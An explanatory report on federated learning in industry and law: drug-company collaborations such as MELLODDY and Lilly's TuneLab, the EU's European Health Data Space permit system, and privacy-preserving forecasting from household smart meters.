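A drug project usually begins with a target, a protein whose activity the drug should change. Chemists test thousands of compounds in an assay, which measures each compound's effect. Anyone who sees the results can learn which target the company is pursuing and which structures look promising. Disclosing a compound can also prevent the company from patenting it, because patents cover only new inventions. Until it files, the company relies on trade-secret law, which protects information only if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

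According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022), patents do not yet protect the vast majority of companies' compound data, so no company will show its data to another. Companies often refuse to share even failed compounds, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery. A rival can still learn from a failed compound which targets the company tried and which chemistry to avoid.

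Drug companies do pool some data, so *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* goes too far when it calls merging their private data "not feasible" for these reasons. In a European project called eTRANSAFE, companies shared more than 10,000 drug-safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. A US consortium, ATOM, combines databases from government, industry and universities. Companies seem to decide what to share based on how much a competitor could learn from it.

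### MELLODDY: a shared trunk and private heads

MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 with money from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the drug industry. Ten drug companies took part, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, along with university laboratories and technology firms. They wanted models that use a compound's structure to predict how it will behave in an assay.

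The companies used about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 assays on some 20 million compounds. They added about 2 billion cruder measurements from mass screening to aid training. Even so, they had tested far less than 1% of all possible pairs of compound and assay.

They could not simply train one ordinary model together, because its list of outputs would have shown every company's assays. They split the model in two instead. The input $x$ is a fingerprint, a list of numbers recording which small chemical fragments a compound contains. For company $n$, the model calculates

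$$h = \sigma(W_0\, x), \qquad \hat{y}_n = W_n\, h$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The weights $W_0$ form the trunk, which turns the fingerprint into a general description $h$ of the compound. All ten companies trained the trunk. The weights $W_n$ form company $n$'s head, which turns the description into predictions for that company's own assays. The head never left the company.

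Suppose company A tests compounds against a cancer enzyme and company B tests whether compounds damage liver cells. Training on A's data may teach the trunk to recognise a fragment that also matters for liver damage, which improves B's predictions without B learning that A has an assay for the enzyme. Each company also removed the names of its assays and targets before loading its data, so the platform identified each assay only by a column number.

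The companies combined their gradients after every training step instead of averaging weights after many steps. This kept their copies of the trunk from drifting apart, but the constant traffic between their systems and the central server became one of the main bottlenecks.

Testing the model fairly was also difficult. If company A trained on a compound that company B had set aside for testing, B's test would be too easy. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the similarity between two companies' compounds is sensitive, so instead of comparing lists to prevent this overlap, each company ran the same software on its own premises to assign its compounds to training or test groups.

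### Who ran the platform and what it could still leak

Each company kept its data in its own Amazon cloud account. Owkin, a French AI company, managed the central account that combined the updates, and Kubermatic, a German software firm, managed the shared infrastructure. Neither competes with the ten companies in making drugs.

An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform. Experts from each company then reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten companies signed off. After that, at least three companies had to review any change to the code. Repairs were slow because only a company's own staff could enter its system, so engineers had to fix faults there without access. One company's mistake could force the other nine to repeat work.

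The companies mainly feared that a rival would learn they were working on a particular compound. In the project's tests, membership inference, which guesses whether a compound was in the training data, was right more than 90% of the time on a single company's update. Differential privacy would have made the models too inaccurate, so the project relied on secure aggregation. The companies also hid the combined update from the server by adding a random mask that all ten knew but Owkin did not.

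A company could still test the shared trunk and learn that one of the other nine had trained on a given compound, but not which one. That protection fails if the membership changes. If B leaves and the compound's trace disappears from the next update, the compound was probably B's. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups.

The ten companies accepted a small remaining risk, although *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2022), the project's results paper, claims in its title that the gains came "without compromising proprietary information". A firm that suspects a rival of working on a compound may find it informative to narrow the source to one of nine companies, particularly if only two of the nine are active in the relevant disease.

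### A modest gain for all ten

All ten companies got better predictions from the shared trunk than from their own models, but the improvement was small. The project measured it as the share of the distance between a company's own score $s_{\text{own}}$ and a perfect score of 1 that federated training closed:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s_{\text{fed}} - s_{\text{own}}}{1 - s_{\text{own}}}$$

| What the model does | Score of the companies' own models | Typical gain | Example |
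|---|---|---|---|
| Sort compounds into active and inactive | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% | 0.70 becomes 0.712 |
| Estimate the strength of the effect | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2% | 0.35 becomes 0.363 |

Oldenhof and colleagues describe the models as typically "4% better" at sorting compounds. This figure is easy to misread, because a model with a starting score of 0.70 improves by just over 0.01. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review that gives the companies' starting scores, calls the improvements modest.

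The models also made confident predictions about unfamiliar types of compound more often. The rate rose by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues, or 12% according to the review. For a chemist about to explore a new family of compounds, this may matter more than the small rise in accuracy.

Gains were larger for assays of toxicity and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound. These properties matter for every drug, whatever its target, so the ten companies' data probably overlapped most on them. Such assays also reveal little about a company's strategy. The platform let companies train a common head for the standard safety tests they buy from the same contract laboratories.

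Computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $120,000 per company, excluding staff time and the audit. When the project launched, its leader, Hugo Ceulemans, said a new drug costs close to $2 billion, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the processors. A model slightly better at rejecting poor compounds could easily repay the computing bill, but MELLODDY measured predictions and did not count the experiments or failed drugs the companies avoided.

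### How competitors divide the gains

A company with a great deal of data may have the least to gain from a federation, because its own model is already good and each extra measurement adds less. The Danish cancer registry similarly gained nothing from Norway's patients. MELLODDY's measure can hide this because it expresses a gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score. A 4% gain raises a company's score by 0.016 if it starts at 0.60, but by only 0.008 if it starts at 0.80.

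Competition makes joining less worthwhile for the larger company, because what matters is its lead over its rivals. If its own model improves by one point while a smaller rival's improves by five, joining has reduced its lead. However, the companies with the most data had the most influence on MELLODDY's trunk, because the project gave every measurement equal weight. The companies tried giving each partner more equal influence, but the model came out worse. The project published the spread of gains across the ten companies without naming them, so outsiders cannot check whether the largest gained least.

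If a group wants to sell a shared model, it also has to decide what each member's data were worth. The usual answer in economics is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. For two companies it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) + v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

where $v$ is the value of a model trained on the data in brackets. Suppose a model trained on A's data would sell for $7 million, one trained on B's for $4 million, and one trained on both for $8 million. A's share is then $5.5 million and B's is $2.5 million.

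With ten companies, the calculation needs a model for each of the 1,023 possible groups, whereas MELLODDY completed 219 training runs in its last year. It also puts secrecy at risk, because it compares models trained with and without one company's data, and a rival could use that comparison to trace a compound to its owner. Oldenhof and colleagues describe private scoring as largely unexplored.

### Lilly's TuneLab

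Eli Lilly, the US drug company, launched TuneLab in September 2025. It offers small biotechnology companies 18 models trained on Lilly's own data, rather than bringing companies together as equals. Lilly says the data cost more than $1 billion to produce and cover hundreds of thousands of molecules, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*. The models predict properties such as a compound's safety and how the body handles it, the area where MELLODDY's gains were also greatest.

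Selected companies use Lilly's TuneLab models for free, and Lilly claims no rights over what they discover. In return, they train the models on their own data and send back the updates, which Lilly combines into improved versions for everyone. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* points out that the partners are in effect helping to train Lilly's models. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project".

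Lilly may gain from partners whose data covers chemistry it has never tried, although it holds far more data than any of them and the argument about large companies suggests it should gain little. World Pharma Today's *Revvity and Lilly expand Lilly TuneLab access via Signals* attributes the value of small companies' contributions to the diversity of their experiments. Lilly also gives up less than a MELLODDY member did, because its partners are too small to threaten it in most markets. A biotech with one promising compound has much more to lose, and it should find out who can see its individual update, because membership inference worked well on single updates in MELLODDY. An outside company hosts the platform, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*, but this helps only if Lilly receives updates already combined.

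Lilly has since widened access through Revvity, a supplier of laboratory software. Lilly does not appear to have published figures for how much its partners' training has improved the models.

### Five companies train a protein-structure model

The clearest gain so far comes from a group that predicts how a drug molecule sits against its target protein. The best-known system for this, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, learned mainly from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive has more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have thousands more from their own projects.

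Apheris, a Berlin company, runs the network. Five members (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) further trained OpenFold3, an openly available counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 private structures. They tested the resulting model on 1,056 private structures they had held back. The companies did not pool their data, so the headline of Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025) is misleading. The figures below come from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* and, for the public average, its *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*.

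| Share of predictions that were | OpenFold3 before | Average public model | After federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about the contacts between protein and molecule | 35.6% | 38.4% | 52.1% |
| Accurate about the molecule's position, to within 0.2 nanometres | 28.9% | 32.2% | 46.8% |

The federated model was also 10 to 11 percentage points ahead of the best public model. Training on any one company's structures would have produced part of the gain over OpenFold3. But the federated model also beat every model trained on a single member's data, which is the more useful finding for a company deciding whether to join. The test structures came from the same five companies, so a company working on other kinds of protein might see a smaller gain.

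This project's gain looks larger than MELLODDY's, although the two are not directly comparable because the projects' scores measure different things. A plausible reason is that each company here had only several thousand structures and the federation roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training, whereas MELLODDY's members each already had decades of assay results.

Apheris says it took under ten weeks to get from the first federated run to the finished model. Before that, each company had to approve the software under its own security rules, and all five had to agree on how to prepare and divide their structures, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Each then reserved 16 high-end processors for the same month. The updates were too large to send after every step, so the companies combined them every ten steps and waited each time for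 the slowest member. Apheris chose this partly so that all five would contribute equally.

The network now has nine members. Four of them, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, are working on a second model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target. They are contributing structures, binding strength measurements and screening results, a mix closer to the data MELLODDY used.

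### South Korea's K-MELLODDY

South Korea's health and science ministries started their own version in 2024 and put the national drug manufacturers' association in charge. They selected 26 projects that July, according to Dailypharm, a Korean pharmaceutical news service. Participants build the shared platform, supply data or develop models on it, and the plan is to choose five model-building projects a year for three years. The Asia Business Daily's *With AI Now Developing New Drugs... Korea Accelerates with 'K-Melody'* says the first goal is a model of absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET).

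Only the ten drug companies supplied data in the European project, but K-MELLODDY also takes data from universities, hospitals and research institutions. If a hospital contributes patient records instead of laboratory results, the project must comply with privacy law as well as protect commercial secrets.

K-MELLODDY's supporters expect its platform to halve the number of metabolism and toxicity experiments and cut costs by more than 50%. MELLODDY's results give little support for savings on that scale, but Korean companies are mostly smaller than MELLODDY's members and may gain more from one another's data. K-MELLODDY is still under way and does not seem to have published a comparison with the companies' own models.

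### Competition law and ownership of the model

The four projects divide the work and the rewards in different ways.

| Project | What a participant gives | What it gets | Who combines the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Updates to the trunk | The trunk, for use with its own private head | Owkin |
| TuneLab | Updates to Lilly's models | Free use of the models, while Lilly gets better ones | Lilly, on a platform that another company hosts |
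| AISB network | Updates and computing time | A share in owning the finished weights | Apheris |
| K-MELLODDY | Data for local training, or models | Use of the shared models | A national platform under the manufacturers' association |

Competition law is also a reason to use a neutral organiser. In the EU and the United States, rivals may do research together but may not use the project to coordinate their business. A list of each company's active targets would show which markets it plans to enter. Hiding assay names and individual updates keeps that list from the federation's members and also protects trade secrets.

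Members of another group, FAITE, including AbbVie and Amgen, are testing federated models for biologic drugs such as antibodies. *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the firm as an independent "trusted broker" that collected information from the companies and gave them only blinded, anonymised analyses. The members could therefore design the project without seeing one another's answers.

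EU rules also influence who gets the model. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements from the ban on anticompetitive deals if, among other conditions, every party gets full access to the final results. In the AISB network, the weights belong to the members who helped train them. Outsiders have no access, and Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, quoting the journal *Nature*, reported no plans to release the model beyond the member companies. This restriction is natural for companies that contributed secret data, but it leaves small companies outside the network with weaker public models.

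Federated learning worked here because the obstacle to pooling data was the companies' own unwillingness to share it. No regulator had to decide whether the updates counted as personal data, so the companies only had to satisfy themselves that rivals would learn too little to matter. The ten in MELLODDY did so with an audit, cryptography and a contract. Neither project has made companies willing to show one another their records, and the four training the new binding model are again keeping theirs in-house.

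Federated learning cannot supply data that nobody has, and BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the whole industry has too few observations of how drugs behave in living bodies and whether they work in patients. Clinical results are also the data most likely to fall under privacy law, so companies that want to train on them will face the same legal questions as hospitals, as well as their own reluctance to share data.

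## The European Health Data Space: access by permit in secure environments

The hospitals and companies in the federations above chose to take part, and each could refuse to hand over its records. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space (EHDS), will often remove that choice. From March 2029, it will oblige hospitals, registries and many companies in the European Union to make health data available for approved secondary uses. Researchers will need a permit from a national authority and will analyse the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they can export only results that contain no personal data.

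Federated learning sends the model to the records, whereas the EHDS usually sends a copy of the records to a secure system where researchers analyse them.

### How a researcher gets access

Each member state must designate at least one health data access body to decide on applications. The regulation lists 17 categories of data that holders must make available, including health records, reimbursement claims, genomic data, disease registries, biobanks, readings from medical devices and wellness apps, and data from finished clinical trials. Individuals and very small businesses are exempt unless their member state decides otherwise.

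A typical project goes through seven steps:

1. Data holders describe their datasets to the access body, which publishes the descriptions in a national catalogue.
2. A researcher, company or public body applies for particular datasets. The application names everyone who will see the data, explains the expected benefit and justifies any need for individual patients' records.
3. The access body grants or refuses the permit within three months of receiving a complete application, or six if it needs more time.
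4. The access body requests the data from the holders, who have three months to supply them. It can give them three more, and it can fine a holder for each day of unjustified delay.
5. The access body normally has two months to prepare the data and put them in the secure environment. Where the project needs individual records, codes replace the patients' names, and the researcher never receives the key.
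6. The people named in the permit analyse the data inside the environment. The access body reviews what they ask to download and releases only non-personal data.
7. The user publishes the results within 18 months of finishing the analysis. A permit lasts for up to ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more, and the data must be gone from the environment within six months of its expiry.

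The usual deadlines add up to eight months between a complete application and the first day of analysis, or 14 months if the access body and the holders both use their extensions. Fröhlich, Funck Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, say that meeting the legal and ethical requirements for a joint health-data project today can easily take one to two years. Agreements on costs, intellectual property and liability often add to that time. The EHDS should therefore be faster, although an applicant may still need an ethics assessment under national law before the eight months begin.

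An applicant who needs only a statistic can ask the access body to calculate it, without seeing the records. A member state can also designate a hospital or registry as a trusted data holder, which assesses applications for its own data, recommends a decision and runs the secure environment. The records then stay with the holder, as they do in federated learning, but this simplified procedure covers only projects that use data from that holder alone.

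### Permitted and forbidden purposes

Only public bodies can get access for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Companies and other applicants can seek permits for teaching, scientific research and improving patient care. EU lawmakers meant research to include privately funded product development, and the regulation expressly covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, so the Swedish hospitals' readmission model would probably qualify.

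The regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, such as raising an insurance premium, refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. It also forbids using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Law enforcement is not a permitted purpose. Nobody may try to identify patients from coded data. A company that does so, or that takes personal data out of the environment, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

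### The timetable and the missing technical rules

The main dates for secondary use come from the regulation and from *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) by DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for member states to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to set rules for secure environments, application forms and the cross-border network |
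| 26 March 2029 | Permits become available for most data, including health records and registries |
| 26 March 2031 | Permits extend to genomic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and environmental influences on health |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can start joining the cross-border network |

The Commission is filling in the details through binding technical rules called implementing acts. ICT&health's *EHDS* reported in October 2026 that the Commission had published three, including one on how data holders must describe their datasets for research. A draft act for HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national systems for secondary use, was open for comment until 29 September, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation.

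The act on secure environments does not seem to have been published, even in draft. It matters most for federated learning, because it will set the technical requirements for the environments and the tools available inside them. TEHDAS2, an EU co-funded project of national health bodies, is writing guidelines for the member states. It put seven drafts out for comment until 28 June 2026 (*Stakeholders invited to comment in a third public consultation*, 2026). The industry association MedTech Europe expects the guidelines by the end of 2026 and notes that they will not be legally binding.

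### An opt-out in place of consent

The EHDS regulation largely removes member states' power under the GDPR to add their own conditions, such as requiring patient consent, for secondary uses within its system. Member states can keep stricter safeguards only for genomic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

The European Health Data Space relies on legal bases other than consent. The hospital has a legal obligation to supply the data, and the access body performs a task in the public interest. The user must show a basis of its own, which for a company could be legitimate interests. IMY had to interpret a phrase about quality development in Swedish law broadly to find a basis for the hospitals' training. With a permit, a hospital would not need such an argument to release the data.

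Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. Access bodies must then leave their data out of projects approved from that point on. The right has several limits:

- Projects that already have a permit can continue. If a woman opts out in 2030, a project that received a ten-year permit in 2029 can use her data until 2039.
- A holder that does not need to know who its patients are does not have to find out just to honour an opt-out. If a registry holds only coded records and cannot tell which are hers, they may stay in.
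- A member state can pass a law that gives public bodies, or organisations working for them, access despite the opt-out. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and the data must be unavailable by other means in time. EU lawmakers gave rare diseases as an example.
- The opt-out applies only to secondary use under the EHDS. The regulation leaves other arrangements for sharing data in place, so a hospital in a separate federation must follow the GDPR and national law but not this opt-out.

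A patient who opts out because she does not want researchers to use her records may not expect that her hospital could still train a shared model on them.

### The case for the EHDS and the objections

EU lawmakers argued that much useful health data already exists but never reaches researchers, and that COVID-19 showed the harm slow access can do. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies sees the EHDS as a foundation for innovation in healthcare, AI and the life sciences. An opt-out tends to produce more complete data than a consent requirement, because most people take no action either way. The system is also more open than most private agreements, since access bodies must publish every application and decision.

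In a joint opinion on the Commission's 2022 proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to exclude wellness app data from secondary use, because the data reveal a great deal about people's daily lives and are less reliable than medical records. Lawmakers kept the data eligible for secondary use but allowed member states to add safeguards. They also added the opt-out.

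For doctors, the main difficulty is confidentiality, because hospitals will have to supply records of what patients told their doctors in private, whether or not the doctors approve. Replacing names with codes protects patients' identities but does not give them back control over who reads about their illnesses. The European doctors' association CPME and the European Patients' Forum have published guides to the new system for professionals and patients.

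Jacquemin links the loss of control over health data to centralisation. In a federated system, she argues, data owners could see who wants to use their data and why, and allow or refuse each request. The EHDS gives that decision to the access body. A hospital that disagrees can complain, but it cannot simply withhold the data. This is an improvement if hospitals refuse mostly to protect their own research, but it removes a safeguard if they refuse mostly to protect patients.

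Small groups of patients are hard to protect in either system. According to the regulation's preamble, even anonymised data on rare diseases still carry a risk of re-identification. Jacquemin makes the same point about STRONG-AYA, a federated project on cancer in adolescents and young adults. It protects patients mainly by combining many patients' results, and it may not have enough patients for that.

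### Studies across several countries

Researchers who want to train a model on brain scans from France and Spain submit one application, which goes to the access bodies in both countries. Each body decides about its own country's data. It can recognise the other's permit but does not have to, so one refusal could still halve the dataset.

With both permits, the researchers could work in three ways.

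| Method | What crosses the border | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy both datasets into one secure environment | Coded patient records | The national authorities must be willing to send them |
| Run the same statistical analysis in each country's environment | Totals and averages | It does not produce one jointly trained model |
| Train one model across the two environments by federated learning | Model updates, in every round | Someone or something must check each update before it leaves |

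The regulation provides for the first method. If the contact points of at least two countries ask, the Commission can host an environment for their combined data, which the countries would control jointly. But the preamble favours "bringing questions to data instead of moving those data" whenever possible, which fits the other two methods better. A preamble guides how a law is interpreted but does not impose duties.

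The checks on downloads suit a researcher who wants to take out a few tables at the end of a project, but not federated learning, in which updates leave in every round. The EXAM study had 20 sites and 200 rounds, so its sites sent about 4,000 updates. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the checks would take about 670 hours, and a ten-minute look at a file of weights would reveal very little. Federated learning would need automatic checks, or a permit that approves the whole training procedure in advance.

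In early work for TEHDAS2, Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2025) propose requirements for linking secure environments and for federated learning between them, in *Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments*. They call the requirements for federated computing tentative because it is "still an active research area". These requirements also go beyond what the regulation demands. The draft is meant to inform the Commission's act on secure environments, so the binding rules could still include federated learning.

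Legal and technical experts are cautious about how much the EHDS will use federated learning. Jacquemin considers the extent uncertain and warns that the EU might use it only to get round administrative problems, not to give people more control. Fröhlich and colleagues, who include researchers at Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, searched the EU's database of funded projects in January 2025 and found eight health projects that mentioned federated learning in their objectives, two of them recently completed. They say there is "a long way to go" before Europe has market-ready systems that can analyse whole populations' health data.

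### Whether a trained model can leave

The regulation permits training algorithms in a secure environment, but its articles on downloads and on users' duties do not mention trained models. Users may download only non-personal data, and the results they publish must be anonymous. Users can therefore probably download a model if its weights are anonymous, but IMY could not settle whether the weights were anonymous in the Swedish hospitals' case.

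An official can check a table by looking for cells that describe only a few patients. Model weights are hard to inspect this way, so an access body would need evidence from attacks on the model, such as the tests that CNIL expects of developers. The regulation does not make clear who should run these attacks. The user has a strong reason to run them, because exporting a model that reveals patient records could count as taking personal data out of the environment, which carries the highest fine.

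A secure environment is a better place than a federation to test whether an attack can recover training records, because the tester has all the records and can compare them directly with what the attack recovers. An access body that links the records can also find patients who appear in two hospitals' data, which the hospitals in a federation cannot easily do.

In *From regulation to realisation*, Tauscher, Kari and Gersch (2026) designed a secure environment around the EHDS rules, with a controlled exit for results called an "airlock". The authors found that their design covered most obligations, but that enforcing permit conditions and keeping a complete record of everything done with the data remained difficult. Both matter for model exports. Without a complete record, an access body could not easily establish which patients' data had gone into a model that later turned out to leak.

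### Finland and England

Finland already has a national system much like the one the EHDS will create. Its permit authority, Findata, opened in 2020, and researchers who receive permits analyse the data in secure environments. According to Fröhlich and colleagues, analysis results and model weights cannot enter or leave these environments automatically, so Finnish sites cannot currently take part in federated training on these data. Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that the EHDS environments must allow federated learning if the EU wants to use it.

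OpenSAFELY, a secure-access system in England, does send the analysis to the data. Researchers in Oxford and London built it in 2020, and it works inside the data centres of the companies that store family doctors' records. Researchers write their programs using invented data, the system runs the programs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. The first study covered 17 million adults and appeared in May 2020, about six weeks after the first national lockdown began. That speed owed a lot to emergency rules on sharing data about COVID-19, so it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary permit takes.

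A later OpenSAFELY study counted vaccinations among about 58 million patients, whose records were split between two companies. The same program ran at both companies, and the researchers added up the results. This is easy for counts because the separate counts add up to the pooled total. Training a model is harder because it needs repeated exchanges, which a final check by staff cannot handle.

### Which reasons for federated learning would remain

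Within one EU country, the EHDS would remove much of the legal reason for federated learning. From 2029, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska could apply for both sets of heart-failure records and train on them together, which is simpler and usually more accurate than federated training. Analysts could also look at the coded records when something went wrong. Fröhlich and colleagues note that the causes of a biased model are extremely hard for data scientists to find without access to the data.

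The hospitals would still have to show that the finished model was anonymous before taking it out of the secure environment, but only once, not for every exchange of weights.

Speed would still be a reason to use federated learning in some cases. The EXAM hospitals recruited partners, trained a model and published it in about eight months, which is as long as an ordinary EHDS applicant may wait to start work. Public health authorities can get a quicker decision, within two months, but the data holders' deadlines still apply. A permanent federation can also retrain its model as new patients arrive, whereas an EHDS user's permit expires.

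Federated learning would also remain useful where the EHDS does not apply. EXAM's sites were on four continents, and countries outside the EU cannot join HealthData@EU before 2035, and then only if they offer EU researchers equivalent access to their own data. The list of 17 categories does not include drug companies' laboratory results on compounds, so MELLODDY's members could keep theirs secret. If clinical trial data contain trade secrets, the access body must add protection and refuse access if a serious risk remains.

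A hospital's unwillingness to share would matter much less, because the hospital could no longer refuse a valid request. But a national authority may accept researchers in its own environment and still not want to send millions of coded records to another country or to the Commission. Federated learning between national environments would suit that situation well, provided the Commission's rules allow model updates to pass between them.

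## Smart meters: forecasting household demand without collecting the readings

Federated learning seems to suit smart meters because electricity companies want to forecast demand from the records of millions of homes, and households often have some say over who sees those records. A device in each home could train a model and send the company model updates instead of readings. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulations on public data. Norway and Belgium run central systems for exchanging meter data, so the claim that readings cannot be centralised is doubtful.

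### What frequent readings reveal

An old meter gives one figure each time someone reads the dial. A smart electricity meter records consumption automatically, often every 15 or 30 minutes, and sends the readings to the network company or supplier. Half-hourly readings add up to 17,520 a year. Yao, Song and colleagues note in *Smart Meter Data Sharing for AI-Enhanced Energy Systems* that meters can also report voltages, power cuts and signs of tampering.

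A home's electricity use usually falls when people leave for work or go to bed, and it stays low while they are on holiday. An electric car charging overnight shows up as several hours of high, steady use. Power use can also reveal sensitive information about businesses. Banerjee, Koti and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids*, give the example of a company whose power use jumps before a major product release.

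Deleting names and addresses does not remove these patterns. Yao and colleagues point out that unlabelled readings still show how a household lives and works, and that membership inference can reveal whether a particular home is in a dataset. The supplier also has to know which home each reading came from to send a bill, so the readings it holds are personal data.

US judges have also recognised that the readings are sensitive. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, carried out a search when its public utility collected readings every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was running an electricity service and not looking for crimes.

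### Who may see the readings

Consent is only one of six legal bases for collecting personal data under the GDPR, so Yao and colleagues are wrong to write that an organisation must first obtain explicit consent. A supplier can use readings for billing under its contract with the customer, and a network company can collect them because national law obliges it to. The legal basis for forecasting is less clear. A supplier might rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to show that it needs such detailed readings.

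Directive (EU) 2019/944, the EU's main law on the electricity market, gives customers access to their own smart meter readings at no extra cost. It lets each member state decide how to manage meter data, centrally or otherwise. Whoever manages the data must give eligible companies access on equal terms and comply with the GDPR.

Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1162, a company that wants a household's readings to provide a service needs the customer's permission, which the customer can later withdraw. A start-up that wanted to train a forecasting model on readings from 1,000 homes would probably need permission from each customer.

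Under a framework dating from 2012, Britain limits access to smart meter readings according to how detailed they are. A supplier may take monthly readings for billing without asking, daily readings unless the customer objects, and half-hourly readings only if the customer agrees. A network operator can collect half-hourly readings without asking if Ofgem, the energy regulator, has approved its plan for combining them so that they no longer relate to a single home.

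Ofgem has since relaxed the rule on suppliers, but only for calculating what they pay for electricity. Under a reform that customers began moving to in October 2025, each supplier pays for what its customers actually used in each half-hour, and takes half-hourly readings to work this out unless the household opts out. Britain therefore allows central collection, but how detailed the readings can be depends on who wants them and why.

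Federated learning does not avoid these questions, because training on a household's readings is still processing. It could even add a consent requirement. EU ePrivacy law generally requires consent before an organisation reads information from a user's connected device, unless the user has asked for a service that needs the information. This rule may apply if a supplier sends a training program to a device in the home and collects the model update. A network company that is legally obliged to collect the readings does not need consent.

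### Why anyone wants a forecast for one home

Suppliers buy electricity in advance and pay a charge when their customers use more or less than expected. Network operators need to know where demand could overload a cable or transformer. They have traditionally used standard load profiles, which describe how a typical customer of each type uses electricity over a day.

*Secure Federated Learning for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Delgado Fernandez, Potenciano Menci et al., 2021) argues that these profiles are becoming less reliable as homes switch to electric heating and cars and people work from home more irregularly. *Flexibility prediction in Smart Grids* (Čaušević, Snijders et al., 2021) adds another use for forecasting. Companies called aggregators pay many small customers to shift their consumption, for example to a windy night, and sell the combined shift on the energy market,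 so they need to predict how much the customers can shift.

### An early simulation with London homes

*Privacy-preserving federated learning for residential short-term load forecasting* (2022), by Delgado Fernandez and colleagues, was one of the first studies to examine privacy protections for household forecasting in detail. The team used the Low Carbon London dataset, which holds half-hourly readings from 5,567 London households between 2011 and 2014. They combined the readings into hourly values and trained models on data from 2013 to predict a home's consumption one hour ahead, then tested them on data from early 2014.

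The simulated federations had between 2 and 23 homes, because simulating more on one system took too much computing. The main measure was the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual consumption in hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $T$ the number of hours. If a home uses 0.50 kilowatt-hours and the model predicts 0.45, the error for that hour is 10%. The team rescaled the readings before training, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for judging the accuracy of a real forecast.

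| Homes | Pooled readings | Federated | Federated with secure aggregation | Federated, homes chosen for similar use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| 17 | 6.9% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| 23 | 7.1% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.0% |

Federated training was less accurate than training on pooled data at every group size. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 20 to 40%, and with 23 homes the error was about 50% higher. The study included no models trained on a single home's data, so it cannot show whether a household would benefit from joining.

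Secure aggregation made training about 30% slower. It should not affect accuracy because it computes the same average, but the error rose or fell by up to 1.6 percentage points. Those shifts probably come from chance in training, so differences of that size elsewhere in the results mean little.

Hiding individual updates matters more for smart meters than for hospitals. A hospital's update combines data from many patients, while a home's update comes entirely from the people who live there, and the aggregator knows the address. Anyone who recovered the household's typical weekday demand from its update would learn something about those people, even without the exact readings.

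The team also tried a more complex neural network. It took about twice as long to train, and its errors were 50 to 142% higher because it memorised the training readings instead of learning general patterns. The simpler network therefore suits a method that has to run on cheap devices.

### Grouping similar homes

For the last column of the table, the team limited the choice to homes in two social and economic groups, then picked the combinations whose consumption was most highly correlated, meaning it tended to rise and fall together. The average error across federation sizes fell by 28%. With only two homes, the error fell from 30% to under 5%.

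The comparison is weaker than it looks because the grouped federations contained different homes from the ungrouped ones. Almost half of the grouped results were better than the pooled model's, probably because the chosen homes were easier to predict.

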